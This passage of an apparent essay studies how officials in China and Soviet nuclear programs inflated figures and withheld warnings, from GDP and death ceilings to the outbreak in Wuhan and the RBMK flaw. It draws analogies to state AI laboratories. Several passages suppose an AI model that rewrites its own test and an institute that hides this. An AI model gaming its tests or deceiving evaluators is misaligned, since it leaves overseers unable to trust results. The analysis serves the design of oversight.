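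Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats*, based a test on this remark. GDP is an abstraction that everyone watches, while electricity use moves closely with it but attracts little attention. If local leaders inflate GDP, it should grow faster than electricity use, and the gap should be largest when careers are at stake. Wallace calculated the difference between the two growth rates for thirty provinces from 2000 to 2009, then compared years in which a province's Party secretary or governor changed with years in which neither did.

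The gap was about one percentage point wider in years of turnover. In quarterly figures for 2001 to 2008, it was 1.2 to 1.6 points wider. Wallace notes that an extra 1.5 points could turn a middling province growing at 10 percent into a top performer.

The evidence is only suggestive. Three of the four annual estimates meet only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance. Wallace could not tell whether the outgoing or the incoming leader inflated the figures, because outsiders see only the date of the change of leader. A leader hoping for promotion might also have caused a real burst of economic activity that used little electricity. The result held up when Wallace controlled for the size of the service sector and growth in construction, where such a burst is most likely, but he doesn't rule out this explanation.

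Wallace also found signs of the same thing across countries. Dictatorships reported an average of $4 of GDP for every kilowatt-hour of electricity consumed, compared with less than $2.89 in democracies, though that could reflect differences in their economies. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Luis Martínez (2022) used a better measure, night-time light recorded by satellites, because statistics offices don't produce it. For the same growth in light, autocracies reported more GDP growth. He estimates that they overstate yearly growth by as much as 35 percent, so true growth of 4 percent would be reported as up to 5.4 percent.

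Martínez found a wider gap where governments had more reason to exaggerate, for example after a country had become too rich to qualify for certain foreign aid, which makes an innocent explanation less likely. But an inflated national figure doesn't prove that officials deceived the ruler. He may know the truth and inflate the figure to impress citizens and investors. In late 2008, as the world economy slumped, China's reported growth fell only to 6.8 percent, but by the start of 2009 electricity production was 10 percent lower than a year earlier. Many observers suspected that Beijing, rather than the provinces, had inflated the growth figure.

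Jiang and Wallace (2017), in *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, studied deception inside the hierarchy by using machine learning to predict a plausible growth rate for each Chinese city. They counted any official growth above that rate as falsification. Cities exaggerated less where higher-level leaders had strong informal networks. Jiang and Wallace argue that these networks give leaders another source of information, in effect a bypass channel, which makes lying less useful. City leaders with a friend above them may also have less need to inflate their figures, in which case the ties would make them more honest without giving higher-level leaders any more information.

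### Deaths that stop at the limit

In 2004, after a series of mining and factory disasters, China's central government gave each province "death ceilings", annual limits on the number of accidental deaths. A provincial leader who exceeded the ceiling could lose the chance of promotion. If the ceiling was 1,300, the leader's promotion was at risk only once the count reached 1,301. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied the effects of the ceilings in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), and Fisman explained them in an interview with the American Economic Association, *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017).

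Fisman and Wang divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling. If nobody manipulated the reports, the ratios should spread fairly smoothly above and below 1. They found many provinces at exactly 1 or just below it, and few just above. The figures had no such break as late as the third quarter, so officials seem to have adjusted the reports at the end of the year, when they knew how close they were to the ceiling.

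Fisman argues that officials found some way to adjust the numbers, which he compares to stories of Chicago police reclassifying homicides as natural deaths. He doesn't claim that deaths went unreported. A reclassified death still appears in the records, but anyone who counts only the category with a ceiling will miss it.

Reported deaths fell by about 45 percent between 2005 and 2012, and some of that decline was probably real. Provinces that also gave their city officials incentives to improve safety saw larger declines. But the bunching at the limit cannot show how much of the decline came from fewer accidents and how much from misreporting. Fisman considers deaths harder to fake than most measures because there are bodies to count, and thinks that anyone relying on softer measures should worry more.

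### What happens when somebody checks

Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, asked whether the central government could stop falsification if it tried. A county's statistics bureau calculates the county's GDP, but county leaders control the bureau's staff and money. They can ask it to make up numbers, have firms overstate their income, or count a company's branches elsewhere as local. In 2009 the National Bureau of Statistics and other central authorities began to punish leaders who did such things, as well as leaders who failed to find severe distortions in their own figures.

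Whether false figures were caught depended on who checked them. The local bureaus were responsible for finding falsehoods, but they had the same interests as the leaders they were checking. In 40 percent of counties, however, the National Bureau already had its own survey teams, which it appointed and paid itself. It had put them there in 2005 to collect data on prices, incomes and harvests. Nian compared these counties with the rest before and after 2009, using night lights as the independent measure of growth.

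Exaggeration fell by 0.58 percentage points more in the counties with teams, or about 5 percent of average reported growth. A county that would have claimed 11 percent growth now claimed about 10.4. Before the reform, exaggeration had moved in parallel in counties with and without teams. Many of the 2005 teams also descended from rural teams whose counties the authorities had picked at random in 1984, and Nian got similar results using that random choice. This design is stronger than Wallace's, but it measures only the extra effect of having a team, not how much falsification remained.

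The teams were less effective where local institutions were weak, perhaps because officials there interfered with them or won them over. They were also less effective where leaders cared more about their careers. Still, counties under scrutiny shifted their policies toward attracting business, bank lending grew, and more firms opened. Nian attributes this to leaders putting more effort into real growth once lying became riskier.

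In the engineer's rule, d is the chance that somebody traces a falsehood to the person responsible. The reform worked mainly by adding observers whom the county leader did not appoint, which raised d.

### Exaggerated success and hidden hazards

None of these methods would catch an institute that kept quiet about a deceptive model. Each checks a reported figure against other evidence, such as electricity use, light or a cluster of figures at a limit. An engineer's log file can't be checked this way unless somebody else has tested the model.

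The size of an exaggeration is also weak evidence of whether officials will pass on a warning. A province that reports growth of 11 percent when the true figure is 10 still gives the center a roughly accurate picture of growth, but an institute that leaves out the rewritten test gives it no information about that test. The finding that counties inflated growth by a twentieth therefore doesn't imply that they would suppress one warning in twenty. The share could be much lower, because concealing a danger is a more serious offense, or much higher, because omissions are harder to detect.

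Wallace reports that county leaders stay in office for about three years on average, so an official who hides a hazard needs it to stay hidden only until he moves on. His successor inherits both the hazard and the records that conceal it.

False statistics occasionally conceal a danger. Around 2000, the central government ordered small coal mines to close because they were unsafe, and reported coal use fell. Officials had under-reported coal use as a result of the closures, and statisticians later had to revise the figures upward. Presumably some of the mines had kept operating, and the false figures helped hide the danger.

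### The Great Leap famine

The worst case is the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that Mao Zedong began in 1958 to transform China's economy through mass mobilization. Local officials over-reported grain harvests to win praise from their superiors. The central government believed them and took its usual percentage of the reported harvest for the cities, which was a much larger share of what farmers had actually grown. Wallace puts the death toll of the famine that followed at about thirty million, though estimates vary widely.

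If the state takes 30 percent of the reported harvest, a county that grows 100 tonnes and reports 100 hands over 30 and keeps 70. If it reports 200 tonnes, it hands over 60 and keeps 40.

Something similar happened nationally. The government first announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but its later statistics put it at 200 million. The harvest fell to 170 million tonnes in 1959, yet state procurement rose to about 67 million, nearly 40 percent of the crop, up from under 30 percent the year before. The state sold some of this grain back to the villages, but not enough.

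Mao had a chance to correct course in the summer of 1959, when the defense minister, Marshal Peng Dehuai, criticized the Great Leap Forward in a private letter to him. Mao dismissed Peng and began a drive against others who held similar views. This gave cadres reason to fear punishment if they reported the true state of their granaries.

Economists have since tried to separate the effect of pressure on officials from the effects of bad weather and bad policy. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011) compared provinces led by full members of the Central Committee with provinces led by alternates, who had no vote and stood to gain a great deal from promotion. Provinces led by alternates had an excess grain procurement rate about 3 percent higher. Kung and Chen attribute about 17 percent of the excess death rate to this difference in rank.

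Liu and Zhou (2017), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, studied how grain targets contributed to the famine. Starting in 1958, the central government assigned most counties an unrealistically high target for grain yields based on their location. Counties on either side of a boundary between target zones should have had similar soil and weather but had to promise different harvests, so Liu and Zhou could compare them to isolate the targets' effect.

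A third study points to a cause of the famine other than lying officials. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, found that the countryside as a whole had kept enough food to avoid a famine of that severity. Surprisingly, more people died in regions that produced more grain per head. They argue that the state decided in advance how much grain to take based on expected production, took a larger share from productive regions, and did not adjust when the harvest fell short. On this account, the rigid rule could have caused starvation even if every cadre had been honest but slow. False reports made the rule deadlier and deprived the center of information that might have led it to change the rule.

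### Why the center puts up with bad figures

Li Keqiang smiled as he dismissed the GDP figures, according to the American cable, so at least some senior leaders have evidently known about the problem for a long time. In explaining it, Wallace first considers who could check the figures. Monitors under a local leader's control do not want to report what they know, and outsiders who would report it cannot easily get the information. Elections and protests would also reveal some information, but they could threaten the regime.

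Nian's survey teams suggest that the center could have checked more than it did. Wallace argues in Good Authority, a political science site, that it held back on purpose, because looking more closely would have made it harder to distance itself from what local officials were doing. After Mao, central leaders watched a few figures, mainly GDP and revenue, and let local officials decide how to produce them. Much of the growth was real, but pollution, bad loans and useless roads did not count.

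Wallace develops the argument in his book *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts* (2022). According to Thornton's review, its most controversial claim is that the center "intentionally limited its vision into localities". Other scholars describe Beijing as watching local experiments closely and learning from them. If Wallace is right, the policy has something in common with the advice that follows from Levitt and Snyder's model, in which a superior does better by promising not to act on everything he learns. A ruler who deliberately limits what he learns can keep that promise more easily.

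Punishing false figures also means admitting that they exist. Wallace mentions a county that in 2013 claimed to have collected more than twice its real revenue, and notes that by late 2015 local officials were blaming weak growth on exaggeration in earlier years. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted that the province had falsified its fiscal data from 2011 to 2014. Putkaradze describes a trap in which an adviser who has been exaggerating cannot start reporting honestly without explaining the sudden drop. A new leader can escape this trap by blaming his predecessor, provided he had no part in the falsification himself.

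The center does not necessarily know which figures to distrust. If Serrato and colleagues are right about the one-child policy, the center promoted mayors based on reports it believed. Leaders may discount GDP figures and still be fooled by others they check less often.

### What changed under Xi Jinping

In 2013, the year after he took power, Xi told officials in Hunan province not to treat development as just GDP growth or judge cadres by it alone. The scoring sheets changed accordingly. Zhen Wang obtained three years of them from Gong'an, a county in Hubei that grades its townships out of 100.

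| Share of a township's score | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic development | 60 | 49 | 42 |
| Party-building, including anti-corruption work | 15 | 26 | 27 |
| Social governance, including public order, the environment and workplace safety | 25 | 24 | 22 |
| Reform, rule of law and innovation | 0 | 1 | 9 |

In 2015, economic work counted for only 33 percent of township evaluations in one Hebei district, though a single district can't represent the whole country. Since then, the central authorities have also added carbon targets to the evaluation of Party and government officials. One Chinese economist quoted in China Policy's *carbon control indicators to evaluate Party officials* describes this as a move from soft guidance to hard constraints.

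Vetoes became rarer and milder. In 2013 a deputy township head in Sichuan resigned and complained publicly about the pressure, which he linked partly to vetoes over public order and workplace safety. Provinces had been trimming their lists, and by 2014 Anhui allowed only five. Failing one often meant dropping to a lower tier of award rather than losing everything. In 2012, for example, a county lost a provincial title over a clean-government veto, but its Party secretary and county head still received 40,000 yuan each. Officials in charge of scoring also conceded that a workplace accident may be due to chance.

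A milder veto ought to give leaders less reason to hide accidents, since a leader who reports one no longer loses credit for the whole year. Nobody seems to have tested whether reporting improved. The Diplomat's *Changing Cadre Incentives* (2024) still described GDP growth as the most significant hard target and said it often became a veto target. Chang and colleagues recount that in September 2024 the Politburo spent an unusual amount of its monthly meeting on the faltering economy and insisted on reaching that year's 5 percent growth target.

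Beijing also moved the calculation of provincial GDP from the provinces to the National Bureau of Statistics, starting in 2019. Wallace's results for 2000 to 2009 therefore describe a system that no longer works in quite the same way, though provinces still supply much of the underlying data.

Local governments now score almost everything, including work that nobody used to measure. In Gong'an, a leading cadre lost half a point each time an inspector caught him drinking at lunch on a working day. Zhen Wang sees this as a fairer balance, because cadres can no longer neglect a task just because it is hard to count. Wallace is more worried, because he thinks the old system failed over what it left uncounted and finds trying to count everything an odd remedy.

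He argues more broadly that Xi has relied less on statistics and more on politics, through the anti-corruption campaign, the concentration of decisions at the top and a stronger role for the Party. Ratigan, who also reviewed the book, asks how much of the old reliance on a few numbers will survive. The change may both help and harm upward reporting. Inspectors have more power to expose a lying cadre, but superiors who grade loyalty have little to go on except their own opinion, which favors the yes-man Prendergast describes.

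The heads of a state AI laboratory would presumably sign for targets too, such as a model's test scores or a release date. If safety were not among the targets, they would gain nothing by reporting a model that rewrote its test. If the center added a veto for serious incidents, they would have a strong reason to classify the rewritten test as something other than a serious incident. Paying them for each problem they reported might work better, though they would soon learn to report many small ones.

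## How complaints, accidents and outbreaks are withheld

Officials can withhold a resident's complaint about a violent police chief, or a doctor's report of a strange pneumonia, from their superiors. Such reports are more like the engineer's log file than growth figures are, and they are harder to study because outsiders usually see only what officials passed on. To learn what was withheld, a researcher needs both the reports that officials passed on and those they didn't.

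### The complaints one city kept

Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, use an email archive leaked in December 2014 from the Party's propaganda department in a prefecture in south-central China, which they call J. Prefecture. Part of the department's job was to monitor residents' online complaints and report them to the provincial propaganda department. It had no duty to check whether complaints were true and no power to punish anyone.

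The archive held 2,768 emails from 2012 to 2014, including 643 monitoring reports that described 3,423 complaints in a sentence or two each. Some reports circulated only inside the prefecture. The prefecture's department emailed others to the provincial department, with a subject line asking provincial leaders to inspect them. Pan and Chen could therefore compare the complaints the prefecture's department chose to record with those it sent up. They concentrated on January to November 2014, when the archive is fullest. After exact duplicates were removed, that period had 1,412 complaints, of which the prefecture's department sent up 590, or 42 percent.

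Researchers then read each complaint and coded what it was about.

| Subject of the complaint | Complaints | Share sent to the province |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture government | 78 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing in counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing in other counties | 136 | 50% |
| Everything else, such as pollution, schools and roads | about 1,010 | about 43% |

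Pan and Chen report the first share as 31 percent, but their counts, 17 of 78 complaints, come to 22 percent. A county counted as having ties if at least two members of the prefecture's top Party committee had worked or been born there.

The department reported some allegations against officials and withheld others. It told the province that a police station chief in one county had allegedly tortured suspects and denied them water for about thirty hours. It withheld a complaint that about ten city-management officers in another county had beaten citizens, allegedly for amusement, outside a building where the county was hosting a provincial conference on petitions and social stability.

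The department had to shorten a list of 1,412 complaints, so leaving some out does not prove concealment. Pan and Chen tested four other explanations for its choices. It might have dropped complaints that were unimportant, based on hearsay, or the prefecture's own job to handle. It might also have favored complaints that the province could learn of anyway from the police or the petitions office, since leaving those out would be easier to detect. After they allowed for these explanations, a complaint about the prefecture's own wrongdoing was still 21 percentage points less likely to be passed up than other complaints. A complaint about a connected county was 11 points less likely to be passed up than one about an unconnected county.

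More important complaints seem to have been less likely to reach the province. Complaints affecting a group were 46 percentage points less likely to reach it than complaints about one person or household, and the most mildly worded complaints were much more likely to reach it than the angriest.

The finding about the prefecture's own wrongdoing is solid. The finding about connected counties is weaker, because it meets only the loosest of the usual significance thresholds once controls are included. The data also could hardly have shown that two of the rival explanations mattered, because only about 1 percent of the complaints needed the province to act and about 1 percent concerned petitions.

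Most of the withheld complaints were still on the internet. The prefecture could delete posts only on websites it ran, which carried 16 percent of the complaints. On those sites, it was more likely to delete complaints about itself. Anyone in the provincial capital could have found most of the rest with a search engine. Pan and Chen infer that provincial officials were not looking for them. Jennifer Pan told Stanford News that however good computers become at mining data, "there is still someone writing a report to summarize findings".

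The head of the prefecture's propaganda department had little to fear, because promotion depended on the prefecture's leaders and not on the provincial propaganda department. A department that sent regular, truthful reports was also following the letter of its instructions, which makes an omission harder to punish than a false number. As of December 2016, Xi's anti-corruption campaign had not implicated any of the prefecture-level officials whom residents had accused.

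All this comes from one prefecture, and its officials may have told the province more by telephone or in person. Pan and Chen answer that other channels would have made omissions riskier, so the omissions they found are stronger evidence of withholding. They also drew a random sample of 54 prefectures. In 45 of them, as in J. Prefecture, the leaders could still win a higher Party rank and their provincial superiors had already won theirs. J. Prefecture's incentives were therefore common, though the other prefectures may not have behaved the same way. Zhuang (2022), in *Intergovernmental Conflict and Censorship*, found similarly that China's local newspapers played down corruption scandals involving senior officials from their own province, even though readers were more interested in those scandals. The newspapers did so more when the official was well connected.

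### SARS and a system that skipped the desks

Severe acute respiratory syndrome, or SARS, emerged in the southern province of Guangdong in late 2002. It infected 8,096 people worldwide and killed 774. China's government waited more than two months before telling the World Health Organization (WHO) and its own public about the outbreak, according to the US Congressional Research Service's chronology *COVID-19 and China* (2020).

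Reluctance to share bad news was one cause of the delay, and the rules made such news easy to withhold. Provinces needed the health ministry's permission to announce an epidemic, according to *Beyond pilotitis*, and the law did not require local governments to report what doctors were calling atypical pneumonia. Routine reporting was also slow. Until the mid-1980s, counties mailed monthly case counts through the city and the province to the ministry, which took 30 to 40 days, according to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*. Computers later sped up some of the work, but the figures still passed through every level.

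In April 2003 the Party dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. The government then built a reporting system that bypassed the intermediate levels. It went into use in 2004 and cost the central and local governments a total of 730 million yuan, according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*. When a hospital entered a case, every level of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), including the national office in Beijing, saw it at once, as Echowall describes. In the six-desk calculation, this cuts the chain to one desk.

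China's system for reporting outbreaks worked for years. During an outbreak of H7N9 bird flu in 2013, hospitals had orders to report cases within two hours of confirming them. In November 2019 the national CDC alerted the public to pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases. The system also had a category for unfamiliar illnesses, "pneumonia of unknown etiology", for patients who did not respond to the usual treatment. Gao Fu, the national CDC's director, said in 2019 that there would never be another SARS incident. These details come from a March 2020 New York Times investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald.

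The successes involved plague and H7N9, known diseases with a test and a reporting deadline, so doctors could report them by filling in a form, without having to decide whether reporting was wise. The official drills had a similar limit, because they rehearsed imported outbreaks, which gave local officials nothing to hide. In July 2019 more than 8,200 officials rehearsed an outbreak brought in by a feverish traveler from abroad, and Hubei province, whose capital is Wuhan, also rehearsed for an imported virus.

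The people who entered reports into the system still had the same superiors as before. Hospitals answered to Party bureaucracies, and over time many began asking local health officials before reporting a troublesome infection. Local CDCs reported to the health commissions and governments of their own cities and provinces, and the national CDC had no direct authority over them. This arrangement is central to *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (Yang 2026), by the political scientist Dali Yang, who has also written a book on the Wuhan outbreak.

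### Wuhan, December 27 to 31

On December 27, 2019, a genomics company in Guangzhou told Wuhan Central Hospital by phone that a sample from a patient's lungs contained a new coronavirus. The same day Zhang Jixian, a respiratory doctor at another Wuhan hospital, told her superiors about three members of one family with an unexplained pneumonia. She reasoned that it was probably infectious, since all three had it at once. Her hospital notified the district CDC, and by December 29 the hospital had reported seven cases to the city and provincial authorities. Nobody had yet entered the cases in the direct reporting system.

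On the afternoon of December 30 the city's health commission sent hospitals an urgent internal notice asking for a count of such cases by 4 p.m. Somebody leaked it within 12 minutes. Ai Fen, head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central, received a laboratory report that wrongly identified a patient's infection as SARS. The virus was a close relative. She circled the word in red and sent the image to colleagues, and Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, passed it on to former classmates.

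That evening Gao Fu, the director of the world's largest disease-reporting system, learned of the outbreak from leaked notices in a group chat. He telephoned the head of Wuhan's CDC, learned that cases were well above the reporting threshold, and alerted the National Health Commission, the country's top health agency, which sent experts the next day. Good Authority's *China’s early warning system didn’t work on covid-19. Here’s the story* (2020), also by Yang, gives this account.

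On December 31 Wuhan announced 27 cases and said most patients were stable. A later study by the national CDC found that the city had 104 cases and 15 deaths in December.

### Wuhan, January 1 to 20

The local authorities then disciplined people who had passed the warning on. On January 1 Wuhan's police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumors, and national television reported this. On January 2 a senior official at Wuhan Central rebuked Ai and told her not to discuss the pneumonia with anyone, including her husband, and she complied. On January 3 the police had Li sign a letter of reprimand for making false statements. He was in the hospital with the virus by January 12 and died on February 7.

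Officials also controlled what counted as a case. On January 3, somebody from a district CDC told the doctor who handled infection reports at Wuhan Central to report this disease only after superiors had given notice. From that day, the city's health commission counted patients only if they had been to the Huanan Seafood Market, where many of the first patients had worked, or had been in close contact with somebody who had been there. City and provincial health officials had to confirm each case.

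A few early cases did enter the direct system on January 3. From January 5 to 17, the national CDC registered no new cases, although hundreds of patients were appearing in hospitals in Wuhan and elsewhere. The evidence is internal bulletins that the Associated Press obtained for an investigation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer published as *China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020).

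Wuhan held two large annual political meetings during those weeks. The health commission issued no updates during the first, from January 6 to 10. On January 11, between the meetings, it revised the total down from 59 to 41. It reported no new infections during the second, from January 12 to 17.

The head of the first team of experts from Beijing told a Hong Kong newspaper on January 6 that there was no evidence of spread between people. A second team arrived on January 8 and also found no clear sign of it, though more than half a dozen doctors and nurses had fallen ill by the time the team left. One visiting epidemiologist recalled that local officials told him the illness was much like seasonal flu and that none of several hundred close contacts had caught it.

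Two warnings from lower levels failed in the same period. In *Dali Yang*, an interview with Peaple (2024), Yang recounts that one major Wuhan hospital ran its own tests without following the central rules, concluded that the virus was contagious and tried to tell the authorities. In Shenzhen, a team under the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung confirmed on January 12 that six members of one family had the virus. Yuen said he informed CDC branches at every level, including Beijing, but the national bulletins did not include the cases.

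On January 13 Thailand reported a case, and the next day the head of the National Health Commission held a confidential teleconference with provincial officials. A memo of the call describes the outbreak as the most severe challenge since SARS and says that clusters of cases suggested spread between people. The government ordered nationwide screening and began handing out test kits. Wuhan's daily count of new cases then rose from four to 17 to 136.

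The public heard none of this until January 20. On January 15 a senior official of the national CDC said on television that the risk of sustained spread between people was low. The same day, he took charge of a group planning for the highest level of emergency. On January 18 a Wuhan community of 40,000 households held its yearly potluck banquet. The city locked down on January 23. The last six days of silence before January 20 are a different problem from failed upward reporting, because the center already had the information and was keeping it from the public.

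### What people still dispute about Wuhan

Nobody seriously disputes that the city failed to use the direct system, that officials reprimanded doctors, or that the case definition left out patients with no link to the market. People disagree about who was responsible and why.

Hubei's authorities maintain that they promptly forwarded the first cases to the national CDC at the end of December. The national CDC has said only that it "learned of" the outbreak, and its deputy director conceded that the direct system had not started up very quickly. No new cases were recorded for two weeks in January, and the Associated Press could not establish whether local officials had failed to report them or national officials had failed to record them. Yuen's experience suggests that at least some information was lost at the national level.

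Wuhan's mayor said on television that he could release information only with permission from above. He was talking about informing the public, which is separate from reporting cases to Beijing.

It is also unclear what Xi Jinping knew. In February 2020 the Party published a speech in which he recalled giving instructions about the virus at a meeting of the top leadership on January 7. State media reports of the meeting at the time did not mention the virus. If his recollection is accurate, some version of the news reached him about a week after it reached Beijing, and the central leadership shares the blame for what followed. He may have heard a mild version, since the national experts were relying on local experts who thought the outbreak was limited.

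Yang gives several motives for silence. Wuhan had just hosted the World Military Games and was eager to attract business, hospitals did not want others to know that their doctors were infected, and local media fill up with reports of achievements in January. He doubts that anyone needed an explicit order to keep quiet. But he also describes an honest mistake. SARS had come from animals, most early patients had a link to the market, and the experts concluded that the market's animals were the source. Some leading experts also favored a narrow definition of a case because it was flu season and a wide one would have required too many tests.

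The definition makes it hard to tell error from concealment, because an official who sincerely believed the outbreak was confined to the market would have written the same rule as one who wanted a low count. If doctors may count only patients with a link to the market, the figures will always show an outbreak confined to it, because the patients who would disprove this are left out. Three of Zhang's first seven patients had no such link. An AI institute could create the same problem by counting a model's deception as an incident only when testers can show that it was intentional.

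Part of the delay may be due to slow procedures rather than deliberate withholding. KSL NewsRadio's *The Wuhan files* describes leaked documents, obtained by CNN, in which the average time from first symptoms to confirmed diagnosis was 23.3 days.

Some specialists judge Beijing less harshly. Michael Swaine, an American analyst of China, argues that the central authorities generally followed their crisis procedures, with the major exception of early reporting. Ray Yip, who once headed the US CDC's office in China, called the wait until January 20 "not an unreasonable delay". Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, pointed out that health officials who raise an alarm too early lose credibility and may find it harder to rouse the public later. But an independent panel set up by the WHO concluded that both local and national authorities in China could have acted more forcefully that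 January (The Journal, 2021).

### The Zhengzhou flood

On July 20, 2021, extreme rain flooded Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, and drowned passengers in a subway train and drivers in a road tunnel. In January 2022, an investigation team sent by the State Council, China's cabinet, reported that 380 people in the city were dead or missing and that officials had at various stages concealed 139 of these deaths and disappearances. The authorities disciplined 89 officials, including the city's Party secretary.

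Fisman's point that deaths are hard to fake was only partly true in Zhengzhou, where officials hid more than a third of the deaths for a time, even though the whole country was watching the disaster. The truth could still come out later because families knew who was missing and investigators could check the names.

### Where the news stops, and for how long

In each of these cases, bad news moved easily until it reached someone who would be embarrassed by it and had power over the messenger. J. Prefecture passed on half of the complaints about counties its leaders had no stake in. Wuhan's doctors informed their superiors promptly, and the city collected the figures within hours. The trouble came when the city and the province would have had to tell Beijing about a failure on their own territory. In a state AI program, the head of the institute would probably be in that position, having signed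 off on the model's results and hired the engineer who reports the problem.

Some parts of the news took longer to come out than others. Beijing learned of the outbreak in Wuhan three days after Zhang's first report, and only because of a leak. The more important fact, that people were infecting one another, took 18 days to appear as a possibility in the teleconference memo and 24 to become public. Gao had heard there was a pneumonia in Wuhan, much as the leader in the earlier example had heard there were irregularities in an evaluation. By one estimate, acting a week sooner in mid-January would have cut infections by two-thirds, and by another, acting three weeks sooner would have cut them by 95 percent.

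The delays ended only because of something outside the chain of command. In Wuhan it was a leaked notice and then a patient in Thailand, and in Zhengzhou it was a team from the central government. Nothing similar exposed J. Prefecture's complaints, and the province may never have heard of many of them. If only one institute used an AI model, its failures would produce no outside evidence like the patient in Thailand.

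### What punishment teaches the next official

In Wuhan, the police went on national television within two days of the leak to announce punishments for speaking out. The Party did not replace the leaders of Hubei's health commission until February 11, or the Party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan until February 13. The mayor and the head of the city's health commission were still in office in May. Yang called the treatment of the doctors "intimidation of an entire profession". Every doctor in the city had just seen how much they could lose by reporting, which is c in the engineer's rule. The penalty for silence, P, came weeks later and fell on a few senior officials, and none of the doctors who had kept quiet were punished.

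The dismissals also left unclear whether a Party secretary had lost his post for hiding an outbreak or for having one. If his successor concludes that the outbreak alone was enough, he has at least as much reason to hide the next one. The record fits this reading, since officials still concealed emergencies in Wuhan after the dismissals of 2003 and in Zhengzhou after those of 2020. This is weak evidence, though, because nobody counts the officials who reported promptly out of fear and so kept their emergencies small.

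Fear can also lead officials to send decisions upward instead of information. According to Yang, Xi later complained that authorities at every level always needed him to make the decision, though the Party under Xi had required local authorities to refer major cases to their superiors. Prendergast's model of yes-men has a similar result.

China has since tried to change the incentives for the person who reports first. A revised infectious disease law took effect in September 2025, and a new law on public health emergencies followed two months later. The two laws protect people who report lawfully and forbid officials to conceal cases or interfere with reports. The state can now also apply its strictest controls to a disease before its cause is known. In February 2026 the national disease-control agency added rewards for the people and institutions that first report a major outbreak. In the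 engineer's rule, these measures raise r and lower c, whereas the dismissals mainly affected P.

Yang expects China to handle the next new disease better than it handled the outbreak in Wuhan, but expects the first uncertain days to remain the hardest test. The Party still directs disease control, local leaders still have careers to protect, and the doctor who files the first report will work for a hospital that answers to those leaders.

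## What engineers reported in state technology programs

A doctor who reports an outbreak did not cause it, but an engineer who finds a fault in a prestige project usually works for the people who designed it and has to report it to them. The best-documented example is the RBMK, the type of Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986. Engineers had found the design's most dangerous flaw more than two years earlier and put it in writing.

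Much of what outsiders know about this comes from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their earlier account of the disaster. *The Chernobyl Accident* reprints a 1991 report for which a commission of the Soviet nuclear regulator went through the designers' letters and files.

### A shutdown that could speed the reactor up

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. Control rods absorb neutrons and slow the reaction, and in an emergency the operator drops them all into the core. Two weaknesses in the RBMK reactor made this shutdown unreliable.

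The first involved its cooling water, which absorbed some neutrons. When the water boiled into steam, it absorbed fewer, so the reaction sped up and made more steam. The designers tolerated a strong effect because the design that produced it also got more energy out of each load of fuel.

The rods were the other weakness. Most had a length of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water, hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 meters of water remained beneath the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out, and the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. Engineers call this a positive scram (a scram is an emergency shutdown). A rod took 18 seconds to descend completely.

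Whether this mattered depended on how much absorbing material was already in the core, which operators expressed as an equivalent number of rods called the operating reactivity margin. The commission cited post-accident calculations of what an emergency shutdown would do at different margins.

| Margin | Effect of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Slowed the reaction strongly |
| About 15 rods | Slowed it only weakly in the first six seconds |
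| 7 rods | Sped it up for the first eight seconds |

### Leningrad, 1975

On November 30, 1975, a fuel channel failed in the first RBMK, near Leningrad, and released radioactivity. Officials attributed the failure to a manufacturing defect in the channel. The following May, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the secretive body in charge of the reactor's design, set up its own commission. The commission's members understood that the design was at fault. The Kurchatov Institute, the project's scientific supervisor, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. The ministry's commission recommended further calculations, and fifteen years later the regulator's commission found that nobody had carried out the recommendations.

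After the accident, the operating regulations for the other RBMKs required the chief engineer's permission to run a reactor with a margin below 26 rods, and an immediate shutdown at 15. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer at Chernobyl, who later went to prison for his part in the disaster, explained in Nuclear Engineering International that staff thought the margin helped them keep power evenly spread across the core. Nobody had told them that it also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work. The control room had no gauge for the margin, and a computer about 50 meters away took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

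Chernobyl had a similar accident in September 1982, when a fuel channel in its first reactor broke. The energy ministry, which ran the plant, did not establish the cause or who was responsible, but it removed the chief engineer and reprimanded the director, Viktor Bryukhanov. Engineers elsewhere knew a good deal about the likely cause, but Bryukhanov later said he had not known that something similar had happened at Leningrad.

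### Two letters about Ignalina

In late 1983, physicists measured the positive scram directly while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the fourth reactor at Chernobyl. Two institutes wrote letters about it.

In a letter dated December 23, 1983, the Kurchatov Institute described how the effect could become dangerous. If a reactor dropped to half power, its margin would shrink and its power would become unevenly distributed. An emergency shutdown might then speed up the reaction. The institute expected a closer analysis to find other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, until that was done, limiting how many of them operators could raise fully. The regulator's commission thought these measures might have prevented the Chernobyl accident.

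The reactor's chief design institute sent its own letter on February 2, 1984. The recipients included the heads of four nuclear plants, Bryukhanov among them. According to a translation published by the website Forgotten Chernobyl, Y. M. Cherkashov, the institute's deputy head, called the effect "a known phenomenon" on which decisions had already been made. He stressed that it had never appeared when all the rods fell together. One of his suggestions was that operators fully raise no more than 150 of the reactor's 211 rods.

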